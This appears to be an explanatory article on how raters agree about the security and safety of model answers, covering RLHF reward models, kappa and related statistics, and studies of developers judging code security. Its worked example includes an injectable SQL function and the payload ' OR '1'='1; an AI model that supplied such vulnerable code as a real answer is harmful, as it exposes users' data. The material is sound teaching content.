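# Rater agreement on secure answers, and what disputed safety labels do to reward models

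## What raters are asked, and how their answers train a model

Companies that build large language models pay people to judge the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some judgments are about how useful an answer is, and others are about whether it is secure or safe. An answer is secure if its code or advice contains no weakness that an attacker could exploit in its intended use, and safe if it does not cause or assist harm. Raters who work independently sometimes disagree, and inter-rater agreement measures how closely their verdicts match. Agreement matters because a model trained on the verdicts learns the raters' oversights and tastes along with their knowledge.

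### Two answers to one request

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that fetches a customer's orders from a shop's database by username. One model answer, A, is short:

```python
def orders_for(cur, username):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE username = '" + username + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Another, B, takes more room:

```python
def orders_for(cur, username):
    """Return the orders placed under one username."""
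    if not username:
        raise ValueError("username is required")
    query = """
        SELECT id, placed_on, total
        FROM orders
        WHERE username = ?
    """
    cur.execute(query, (username,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Both functions find the right orders for an ordinary username, but they pass it to the database differently. Answer A pastes it into the text of the command, so a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name makes the condition true for every row, and the function returns every customer's orders. This weakness is called SQL injection, and its catalogue entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 89*, describes it as user input that the database interprets as SQL rather than as ordinary data. The flaw is old but still common, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before.

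Answer B uses a parameterized query, which sends the command and the username separately, with a question mark as a placeholder for the name. The *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends this method. Removing suspicious characters from the input instead is brittle, and attackers can often get around it, according to Industrial Cyber's article on the alert, *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*.

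A developer asked which answer is more useful could reasonably choose A. It is three lines long and returns every column, and somebody who wants to run it once on a private copy of the table can just paste it in. Asked which answer is more secure, the same developer should choose B. (The request doesn't say where the usernames come from, though, and an attacker couldn't exploit A if only the analyst ever types them.) A record that "A beat B" therefore means very little unless it includes the question the developer was asked.

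In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked software developers to pick the code they would use, as a measure of general preference, and to compare two programs on security alone. They also trained models to choose between two pieces of code according to a written criterion. When they left the criterion blank, accuracy on the same security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for a smaller one. Accuracy held up much better with a broadly worded criterion, at 92.3% and 91.8%. These judges were models, so the size of the drop should not be assumed to apply to people.

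The wording of the user's request can also influence a verdict. Liu and colleagues built their security pairs by running a static analyzer, which searches source code for known weak patterns without executing it, and having GPT-4o repair each flaw it flagged. They then had to rewrite the requests, because the originals described the flawed versions. One original request was for a "SHA1 hash", an outdated way of fingerprinting data, and DeepSeek V2.5, acting as judge, chose the insecure program that followed the request literally.

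### Secure code and harmless answers

The questions "Is it secure?" and "Is it safe?" can have opposite answers. A server program that collects stolen passwords may use parameterized queries throughout, so its code is secure, but an answer that supplies it is not safe. Answer A is the reverse case. The user's purpose is innocent and a rater looking for harmful content would probably pass the answer, but it leaves a shop's customers exposed. Safety is the broader notion because a rater may well count an exploitable flaw as a harm, though whether raters do so depends on their instructions.

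Security and harmlessness labels are also studied differently. In studies of code, which bear on security labels, a researcher can check a rater's answer by running the program, attacking it, or passing it through a static analyzer. The outcome serves as the reference label, the one that a test treats as correct. For harmlessness, the reference is usually the judgment of another group of people, or a written policy that people must interpret. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists safety among the early and popular uses of the technique. That work aimed for a model both helpful and harmless, and its raters judged conversations. Raters might therefore agree on which conversations are harmful, and judge them correctly, even if developers fail to spot injection flaws in code.

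### Rating formats

The simplest format is a yes/no label on a single answer, such as whether a piece of code contains an exploitable weakness. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products collect labels of this form. Each label depends on the rater's strictness, which is how serious a problem must be before that rater calls an answer insecure or unsafe. A graded score, say from 1 to 5, lets the rater report a minor problem as minor. But anyone who later needs a yes or no must still choose a cutoff, and one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 2.

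With a preference pair, raters don't need an absolute threshold because they only choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. RLHF usually uses such pairs, partly because, according to Lambert, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But the label is purely relative, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. If a rater is asked which of two functions is more secure and both are vulnerable to injection, one of them may well enter the training data as the preferred answer.

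Some rating scales let raters mark a tie when they think neither answer is better on the quality asked about. Lambert describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Forcing a choice produces a label for every pair, but the label doesn't show whether the rater had a reason for a slight preference or saw no difference and guessed.

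Liu and colleagues allowed ties in their security comparisons, and their results show how much this can matter. The static analyzer had distinguished a vulnerable program from a repaired one in all 207 pairs, but the developers, three to a pair, rated 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. Their accuracy was 59.7%, with each tie counted as half a correct answer. This implies that they picked the secure program in about 87% of the remaining pairs, so the low score reflects differences they did not see much more than wrong choices. If ties had been forbidden, the developers would have had to guess when they saw no difference, and some of those guesses would have become wrong labels.

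Much of this detail is lost before training. Lambert notes that the eight-point judgments went into reward-model training only as a record of which answer won. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that developers often reduce judgments to a chosen and a rejected answer in this way, and that they sometimes adjust for differences between individual labelers without documenting or sharing how.

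### From the label to the reward model

Three developers are asked which answer in the pair above is more secure. Two pick B and one picks A. Their ratings must be combined into one training label, and a majority vote gives B, but other rules are possible. For their general-preference test set, Liu and colleagues started from 309 coding tasks and kept 145 pairs on which the three annotators' preferences did not conflict. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the contested cases.

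The label then goes to a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Suppose the reward model gives the secure answer B a score of 1.5 and the injectable answer A a score of 0.5. The gap in B's favor is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. That chance would be 50% if the gap were 0 and about 88% if it were 2.

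Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label of B and 1.31 for a label of A, so a label of A narrows the gap between the scores much more than a label of B widens it, and repeated labels of A eventually reverse their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A tie can enter the same calculation as a label of 0.5, where 0 and 1 stand for a win by one side or the other. *RENEW* (2026) treats ties this way in comparisons of recorded behavior rather than text.

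The gap between two scores shows how often raters prefer one answer, but not why they disagree. If 73 raters in 100 choose B, the formula gives a gap of 1, whatever the other 27 were thinking. Some may have made a mistake in reading the code, and would change their label if somebody demonstrated the attack. Some may differ in strictness, understanding the flaw but not thinking it serious enough to count against the answer. Others may differ in values, agreeing about the flaw and its seriousness but giving more weight to something else, such as brevity or the user's freedom to take a risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the answer the rater used, and does not claim that human values lie on a single scale.

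Raters can unanimously choose the wrong label. In one pair of programs from Liu and colleagues, all three developers preferred the less secure one. It called `os.popen`, which passes its command through the system shell and lets an attacker add their own commands. The other program called `subprocess.run` in a way that bypasses the shell.

### From the reward model to the trained model

In the last stage of RLHF, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. No person reads most of these answers. Any preference the reward model learned from a few thousand judgments, including one for short database code, now affects the score of every query the language model writes. Lambert calls the reward a proxy for the real objective at best, and warns that a model can over-optimize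 it.

A single "which is better?" label also hides how each rater weighed usefulness against security. Some recent systems for training code models make that weighting explicit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) computes the reward as 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. The functional score depends on running the program. It gives partial credit because many generated programs fail every test, and a count of tests passed would not distinguish an almost correct program from nonsense. If answer A earned the full functional score and Bandit gave it the full penalty, its reward would be 0.6, while a secure program with a functional score of one half would earn 0.7. Because the weights are explicit, people can dispute them. The small pilot gives no evidence on how well they work, because Bandit flagged nothing in any of the generated programs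 and the security score stayed at its maximum throughout.

### Evaluators in place of people

Developers also use labels to train or check evaluators, meaning safety classifiers and automated judges that label answers in place of a person. The obvious motive is cost. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study needed 7.8 minutes each for an average pair, and the researchers estimated that a three-person judgment would cost $6.10 even at California's minimum wage. An evaluator can score the output of a whole training run, and its scores can also serve as rewards. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a reward model to detect vulnerabilities and then uses it to train a code model.

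*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) uses no human labels. Before training starts, a language model playing the attacker reads sample solutions and writes a fixed set of probes for each task. During training, the security reward is 0 if an admitted probe produces an actual violation, and 1 otherwise. This is appealing for answer A, because a probe can try the injection. But if no probe triggers a particular flaw, answers with that flaw get a security reward of 1 every time, unless a probe exposes another violation. This is a systematic label error, a wrong label that recurs for a certain kind of answer, unlike random label error, where the chance of a wrong label does not depend on what the answers contain.

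No method of checking code supplies a reference label beyond dispute. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark built from documented vulnerabilities in real software projects, describes the drawbacks of several methods. Expert review is laborious and hard to scale. The verdicts of language-model judges vary with the wording of the prompt, the model version and the randomness of the output. General-purpose static analyzers raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and test cases that must suit every programming framework under-report vulnerabilities. Lian, Wang and colleagues instead wrote separate detection rules for each known vulnerability and tuned them until the rules caught the original flaw. These rules can check repeatably whether that flaw has come back, but they don't detect new weaknesses of other kinds in the same code.

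## How to measure agreement between raters

Since every method of checking code has faults, researchers often give the same programs to several people and compare their verdicts. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a static analyzer's warnings help language models write secure code. One of its test sets, RiskyPy, contains Python tasks that tend to draw insecure solutions from models. RiskyPy's makers had used static analyzers to choose the tasks, so scoring the solutions with the same analyzers would have been circular. Lunghi and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.1 as the judge instead. To find out whether its security labels resembled those of experts, they gave two software engineers the same programs and compared their verdicts.

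The engineers, who had eight and seven years of experience, independently labeled the same 50 randomly selected solutions as secure or insecure. One engineer called 30 solutions secure and the other called 17 secure. They agreed on 33, labeling 15 secure and 18 insecure. Of the 17 they disagreed on, the more lenient engineer called 15 secure and the stricter engineer called the other 2 secure.

| | Strict engineer: secure | Strict engineer: insecure | Total |
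|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient engineer: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Lenient engineer: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label, here 33 out of 50, or 66%. It is easy to understand, but two people who labeled the programs at random would also agree some of the time. Suppose one of them called 60% of the programs secure and the other 34%, the same shares as the engineers. Both would say "secure" for 0.60 × 0.34 = 20.4% of the programs and "insecure" for 0.40 × 0.66 = 26.4%, so they would agree on 46.8% by chance.

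Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond that level. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

and for the two engineers it gives

kappa = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.192 / 0.532 = 0.361

The engineers agreed 19.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 53.2, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. It applies when two raters label all the same items and the labels have no order, as with secure and insecure.

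Raters can agree and still be wrong, as the three developers were when they all chose the `os.popen` program. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, distinguishes reliability, which is consistency between raters, from validity, which is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure.

### How a difference in strictness limits kappa

These two engineers could not have reached a kappa of 1, because one passed 30 programs and the other passed 17, so they must have labeled at least 13 programs differently. Their agreement would be highest if the lenient engineer had passed all 17 programs that the strict engineer passed. They would then agree on 17 secure programs and 20 insecure ones, which is 37 out of 50, or 74%. Chance agreement stays at 46.8%, so the highest kappa they could have reached is (0.74 − 0.468) / 0.532, or about 0.51. *Challenges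 and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* lists this maximum among the figures that researchers can report beside kappa to warn readers that it may not represent the data well.

The engineers disagreed on 17 programs, only four more than the minimum possible given how many each passed. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from a difference in strictness, and little of it from different views about which programs were worse. Strictness can explain the 15 programs that only the lenient engineer passed, but not the two that only the strict engineer passed.

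Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the engineers differed mainly in strictness. The counts fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because an engineer who notices more flaws will also pass fewer programs. The practical effect is large either way, since one engineer labeled 40% of the programs insecure and the other labeled 66% insecure.

### The automated judge and the two engineers

The judge agreed with the lenient engineer on 37 of the 50 programs (74%, kappa 0.463) and with the strict engineer on 36 (72%, kappa 0.467). Both figures are higher than the engineers' agreement with each other. On the 17 programs that divided the engineers, the judge sided with the lenient one nine times and the strict one eight times. Lunghi and colleagues reasonably describe the judge's labels as within the range of human disagreement, and the near-equal kappas make the judge appear to stand about halfway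 between the two engineers.

The underlying counts are less even. Only one set of counts reproduces all the published percentages and kappas:

| Engineers' labels | Programs | Judge: secure | Judge: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both secure | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Secure only to the lenient engineer | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Secure only to the strict engineer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both insecure | 18 | 4 | 14 |

The judge's kappas with the two engineers differ by only 0.004, but the patterns of disagreement behind them are different. The judge passed 29 programs and the lenient engineer passed 30, so their kappa could have been as high as about 0.96. It was less than half that because the engineer passed seven programs that the judge rejected, and the judge passed six that the engineer rejected. The judge's kappa with the strict engineer was close to its maximum of about 0.54, and in 13 of their 14 disagreements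 the judge passed a program that the engineer rejected. So the judge was about as strict as the lenient engineer but agreed more with the strict engineer about which programs were worst.

Where the two engineers agreed, the judge matched them on 28 of 33 programs (84.9%, kappa 0.699). This is the most favorable of the published figures, but programs on which experts agree are probably easier to judge. In four of the five mismatches, the judge passed a program that both engineers had called insecure. That is the more worrying error for a security judge, but both engineers called only 18 programs insecure, which is too few for a reliable error rate (the 95% interval for 4 out of 18 runs from about 9% to 45%).

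The choice of reference label also affects the study's conclusions about static analyzers. Of the working RiskyPy programs that the analyzers flagged, 39% to 52% were secure by the judge's labels, so those warnings would count as false alarms. If the strict engineer's labels had been the reference, the share of false alarms would probably have been much lower.

### More raters, missing labels and graded scores

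Cohen's kappa works only for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more raters, as long as every item receives the same number of labels. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If three raters label an answer safe, safe and unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The observed agreement is the average score over all items. Chance agreement is based on the pooled labels of all the raters. If a share p of those labels are "safe", then Pe = p² + (1 − p)². The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

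Real labeling projects are often messier, because raters skip items or each person labels only a part of the collection. Krippendorff's alpha can use such data, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for crowdsourced labels with missing entries or unequal contributions. Alpha counts disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For yes/no labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For graded scores, the researcher can choose a distance that makes a 1 against a 5 count more than a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, but only works for two raters.

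Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, its Pe is 2p(1 − p), where p is again the pooled share of one label. If nearly all the labels are the same, this estimate is close to 0, while the estimate in Cohen's and Fleiss' formulas is close to 1. James describes AC1 as more stable than kappa when one label dominates. AC1 works for any number of raters and unordered labels, and a companion statistic, AC2, covers ordered labels.

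Applied to the two engineers' 50 programs, the statistics come out as follows.

| Statistic | Where it applies | Value for the two engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two raters at a time; no allowance for chance | 66% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, same items, unordered labels | 0.361 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Usually three or more raters, equal number of labels per item | 0.318 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing labels, unordered or graded | 0.324 |
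| Gwet's AC1 | Any number of raters, unordered labels, one label may dominate | 0.322 |

Cohen's kappa is the highest of the chance-corrected values because it alone keeps the two engineers' label frequencies separate. The others pool them, as if both engineers had called 47% of the programs secure, which raises chance agreement from 46.8% under Cohen's formula to 50.2% under Fleiss'. The difference between the engineers therefore slightly raises Cohen's kappa for a given number of matches, although it also limits how many matches are possible. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces the discussion of such effects to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described two paradoxes that depend on how evenly the labels divide and how similar the raters' frequencies are. For two raters with complete labels, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa (0.324 and 0.361 here), although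 James calls them mathematically equivalent.

All these figures describe individual labels, but the average of several ratings can be much more reliable than any one of them. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators gave grades from 0 to 4, and alpha for a single grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff regards as reliable. The intraclass correlation, used here to measure the reliability of the panel's mean grade, was 0.802. A low alpha is therefore a reason to collect more ratings per item, and only sometimes a reason to discard the ratings.

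### When one label is rare

Most answers from a well-trained model are harmless, so raters who look for harm mostly record the same label. Here is an invented example. Two raters check 100 answers. Both pass 94, both flag 2 as unsafe, and each rater flags 2 more that the other passes. They agree on 96%. Each rater passes 96 answers and flags 4, so chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3%, and

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48

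AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7%, and the result is

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768) = 0.96

If the same 96% agreement had come from a balanced collection, with 48 answers passed by both raters and 48 flagged by both, kappa would have been 0.92.

Half of this gap depends on what the reader wants to know. The raters almost certainly gave the same label to an answer picked at random, but if one rater has flagged an answer, the chance that the other flagged it too is only 50%. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting agreement for each label separately. For flags, agreement is twice the number of joint flags divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements, or 4 / (4 + 4) = 50%. For passes, it is 188 / (188 + 4), or 98%. In that article's data from eye examinations, the figures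 were 94% for "yes" findings and 22% for "no" findings.

AC1 can be high even when raters never agree on which answers are unsafe. Suppose the two raters still flag four answers each, but never the same ones. They now agree on 92 of the 100 answers, all of them passes. Kappa falls to −0.04, while AC1 is still 0.91 because it measures whether the raters mostly give answers the same label. If the labels are meant to teach a model to recognize unsafe answers, kappa is the better guide, since these raters don't agree on a single example of one.

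Another common correction is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half for two labels and so reduces to 2 × Po − 1. The invented raters would score 0.92. This is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds nothing for a reader who already has the percentage. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how consistently observers describe city streets, warns that PABAK ignores differences in how common a feature is, and advises reporting PABAK alongside kappa.

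Published studies show the same gaps. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* answered "yes" to one question in 11.8% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewing a sample of 25 records agreed 92.6% of the time, but their overall kappa was 0.067 because they nearly always chose the label "correct". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 where one annotator never varied the label. Kappa is always zero in that case, because the raters agree exactly as often as expected by chance. If one rater passes every item and the other passes 95%, they agree on 95% of the items, and the agreement expected by chance is also 95%, whichever items the second rater flagged.

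The most extreme case comes from Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. Five language models sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for working code and requests for information. All 473 prompts from one source, a collection of requests for malware, received the consensus label "code", yet Fleiss' kappa for them was −0.001. Another source had 320 prompts, all five models labeled every one of them "code", and the reported kappa was 1.000. The difference between these results may be a couple of votes. Two dissenting votes on separate prompts, out of 473 × 5 = 2,365, would be enough to give −0.001. The 95% interval ran from −0.003 to 1.000, so it excludes almost nothing. Young and Moody explain the value as an absence of variation in the labels, and they are right. Over all the sources together, where both labels were common, kappa was 0.876. (The raters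 were models, so none of this shows how well people would agree.)

For safety labels, a low kappa may mean that raters disagree about what is unsafe, or only that the sample contained too few unsafe answers to tell. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed labels as common in safety evaluation and therefore reports percentage agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Reporting the full table of counts is better still, because readers can compute every statistic in this section from it. For two raters and two labels, the table has four numbers.

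### What "fair" and "substantial" mean

Many papers describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". Using this scale, Lunghi and colleagues describe the engineers' agreement with each other as fair, the judge's agreement with each engineer as moderate, and the judge's agreement with their shared labels as substantial.

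Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" suggest more precision than a sample of 50 programs can support. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.58 for the engineers' kappa, which runs from "slight" to nearly the top of "moderate". Agreement between the engineers is "fair" and agreement with the judge is "moderate", but that difference depends on three or four programs. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many programs.

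The scale also doesn't adjust for the limits that label frequencies place on kappa. The two engineers' kappa could not exceed 0.51, so their agreement could never have been rated "substantial", however similarly they ranked the programs. The scale rates agreement as only "moderate" for the invented raters who agreed on 96% of answers, and as "poor" for the five models that reached the same consensus label on all 473 malware requests.

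Researchers don't agree on the cutoffs either. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but notes that many texts set the cutoff at 0.80. James reviews stronger objections. Wong and colleagues consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare a result with those from repeated labeling of the same material. Klie and colleagues examined 591 language datasets and found that many papers report kappa without considering label imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise. These critics have the better case. Words such as "strong" are harmless as shorthand when the number appears beside them, but no conclusion should depend on which word applies.

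A figure labelled "agreement" may be kappa rather than the percentage of matching labels. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, compares automated judges with human labels in a column headed "Agreement (%)". The column holds Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, and GPT-4o scores 78.9. The human labels were 30.4% "fulfillment" and 69.6% "refusal". If GPT-4o used the labels in about the same proportions, a kappa of 0.789 means it matched the human labels on roughly 91% of the answers. A reader who took 78.9 for the percentage of matching labels would think the judge made more than twice as many errors as it did.

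### Comparing agreement on safety with agreement on usefulness

*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) seems to allow a comparison between agreement on security and agreement on one part of usefulness, whether the code works. Three reviewers with more than six years of Python experience judged whether 30 programs were functional. Mean kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.089, far below the 0.361 for security. Taken at face value, this would mean that programmers agree more about security than about whether code works, which would be surprising.

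The numbers don't support that claim. The reviewers applied the definition of "functional" so differently that one rejected 3 of the 30 programs and another rejected 24. Two raters with those rejection rates can't reach a kappa much above 0.05, whichever programs they reject. Krippendorff's alpha, which pools the reviewers' labels, was −0.061, so whether agreement was above or below chance depends on the statistic used. The reviewers also saw different programs from the security engineers, and the automated judge had accepted half of the reviewers' sample as functional. The two papers also describe slightly different material. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues have 101 tasks and report that the functionality judge matched the majority of reviewers in 89.7% of cases, whereas Lunghi and colleagues have 73 tasks and cite 83.3%.

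A fair comparison would ask the same raters about the same answers. Raters differ in strictness, and in RiskyPy this was enough to account for most of the disagreement about security. Some answers are also harder to judge than others. An obvious injection flaw is easier to agree on than a subtle mistake in a permission check, and a program that crashes at once is easier than one that returns a slightly wrong total. The order of the questions should also vary, so that a rater's judgment of safety doesn't always influence their judgment of usefulness.

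The rating format has to match too. If two raters agree on 72% of preference pairs and use both options equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.44. If they also have a tie option and use all three options equally often, chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 72% gives a kappa of 0.58. Comparing agreement on yes/no safety labels with agreement on a five-point usefulness scale would mix the effect of the question with the effect of the scale.

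Label frequencies are harder to equalize. In ordinary use, perhaps one answer in 25 is unsafe, while half are useful. By the earlier arithmetic, 96% agreement on both questions would then give a kappa of 0.48 for safety and 0.92 for usefulness. Researchers can add more unsafe answers to the sample, but the result then describes agreement on that sample, not on everyday output. It is safer to publish how often each rater used each label and the agreement on each label, so that readers can see whether a gap between two kappas comes from the raters or the mix of answers.

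Finally, the difference between the two kappas needs its own confidence interval. Young and Moody obtained theirs by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculated kappa, and repeated this 10,000 times. A study of safety and usefulness could draw the same answers for both questions each time and record the difference between the kappas. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to come from the choice of answers. It could still come from the choice of raters, because this procedure resamples the answers but not the raters, and a study with two engineers can't show how another two would have labeled the same 50 programs.

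## Do raters agree on whether code is secure?

Published studies report agreement ranging from a little above chance to close to consensus. The two engineers who labeled RiskyPy solutions reached a kappa of 0.361, while three security experts in another study reached 0.791. Neither figure measures how well ordinary developers find flaws, and many people who rate code are probably ordinary developers.

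### What developers noticed in 207 pairs

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran an early study of this question with 18 software developers. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair of programs, and their majority vote decided which was correct, which was faster or which was more secure. The format was the same for all three comparisons, so the study also shows whether security was unusually hard for these raters to judge.

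The panels scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores count ties as half right, and the table lists ties separately from right and wrong answers.

| Question | Pairs | Right | Tie | Wrong | Right when the panel chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

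The security panels called 153 pairs equal, chose the correct side in 47 and chose the wrong side in 7. When they chose a side, they were right 87% of the time (95% interval 76% to 94%). That is at least as good as their record on efficiency, where they usually chose a side and were often wrong.

If a company had forbidden ties and the panels had tossed a coin for each of the 153 pairs, about 40% of all the security labels would have been wrong. The coin tosses would have caused more than 90% of those errors.

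The developers did not seem to know that they were missing anything. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three questions, so a company that discarded low-confidence labels would have kept them all. For security, 80.8% of the ratings came with high confidence and 19.2% with very high confidence, compared with 11.3% very high for efficiency. Some of the developers' notes suggest that they missed things because judging speed or security takes specialist knowledge, whereas they could test correctness by running the program. Haste is a poor explanation, since they spent about 9 minutes on average on security and efficiency pairs and 6.8 on correctness pairs.

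These figures measure accuracy, and we can infer little from them about agreement. When a panel called a pair equally secure, all three developers may have thought so, or two may have thought so while the third spotted the flaw. In the first case every pair of raters matches, and in the second only one pair in three does. Liu and colleagues report no kappa, so the developers may have agreed almost completely about the tied pairs or hardly at all. The difference matters a lot to a company because a majority vote discards a lone dissenter's label, even when the dissenter has found a real flaw.

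### Were the developers wrong to call so many pairs equal?

The 59.7% figure is only as reliable as its reference labels. Liu and colleagues started from 351 flagged Python vulnerabilities in CyberSecEval, a benchmark of insecure code, and 207 pairs ended up in the test. "Secure" means only that the static analyzers no longer flagged the code after GPT-4o repaired it.

A tie could be the better answer in two situations. The flagged pattern may be harmless in the program's intended use, or the repaired program may still contain another flaw that the analyzers don't look for. One pair compared the outdated SHA-1 fingerprint with the stronger SHA-256. The difference matters if the program signs documents, because an attacker could try to prepare two documents with the same fingerprint, but not if it finds duplicate photos on its owner's disk, where there is no attacker. The developers could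 rarely have known which use to assume. To keep the test fair, the researchers had removed comments from the code and reworded the requests, which also removed hints about where the code would run. Liu and colleagues list the missing project context among the limits of their work.

Analyzers also disagree with each other, much as people do. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues ran two of them, Bandit and Semgrep, on the same 101 programs written by the model Qwen3-4B. Bandit passed 9.9% of the programs and Semgrep passed 32.7%, so they disagreed on at least 23. They disagreed on at least 30 programs written by a second model, Seed-Coder-8B. When one analyzer labels one program in a pair secure and the other insecure, the second analyzer may well give both programs the same label.

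False alarms by the analyzers could explain only some of the pairs that developers called equal. In the RiskyPy security study, the automated judge labeled 39% to 52% of the working programs that analyzers had flagged as secure. If the same rate held here, between 81 and 108 of the 207 pairs would contain no real difference. The developers called 153 pairs equal, so even if they recognized every harmless pair, they missed a real flaw in at least 45 others, about as many as they got right. That 45 is only a rough estimate, because the false-alarm rate comes from different programs and a model's judgment, but it is hard to find an assumption under which the developers did well.

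Some of the individual pairs also leave little room for excuses. The pair with `os.popen`, which all three developers got wrong, is one. And several large language models chose the analyzers' side in more than 95% of the pairs, so the differences were visible in the code to a reader who knew what to look for. (Those models may simply have learned the same lists of risky functions that the analyzers use.)

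### Three experts with a shared rubric

People who know what to look for agree much more. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, compared parameter-efficient ways of training code models to write more secure programs. They scored the programs with static analyzers, then asked three security experts, averaging 7.3 years in the field, to check a random sample of 300. The experts independently labeled each program secure or insecure, using a standard rubric that covered input validation, error handling, cryptography and authentication. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.791.

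That kappa is reported without the experts' label frequencies, but the possible range for how often they agreed is narrow. If they called half the programs secure, two experts picked at random gave the same label about 90% of the time. If they called 80% secure, the figure is about 93%. At those rates, the three experts were unanimous on all but 30 to 47 of the 300 programs.

They also matched the combined verdict of three analyzers (Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk) in 87.3% of cases, compared with 59.7% for the developers. The developers' figure counts ties as half, which gives a fair estimate of how they would have scored on single programs. A developer who thinks two programs equally secure would presumably give both the same yes/no label and be right about exactly one. Half of the developers' programs were vulnerable, so guessing would have scored 50%, and their chance-corrected agreement with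 the analyzers is about 0.19. Guessing was easier for the experts, because the analyzers passed roughly four in five of the working programs in that project. If the experts' sample had the same mix, their chance-corrected agreement with the analyzers was about 0.60.

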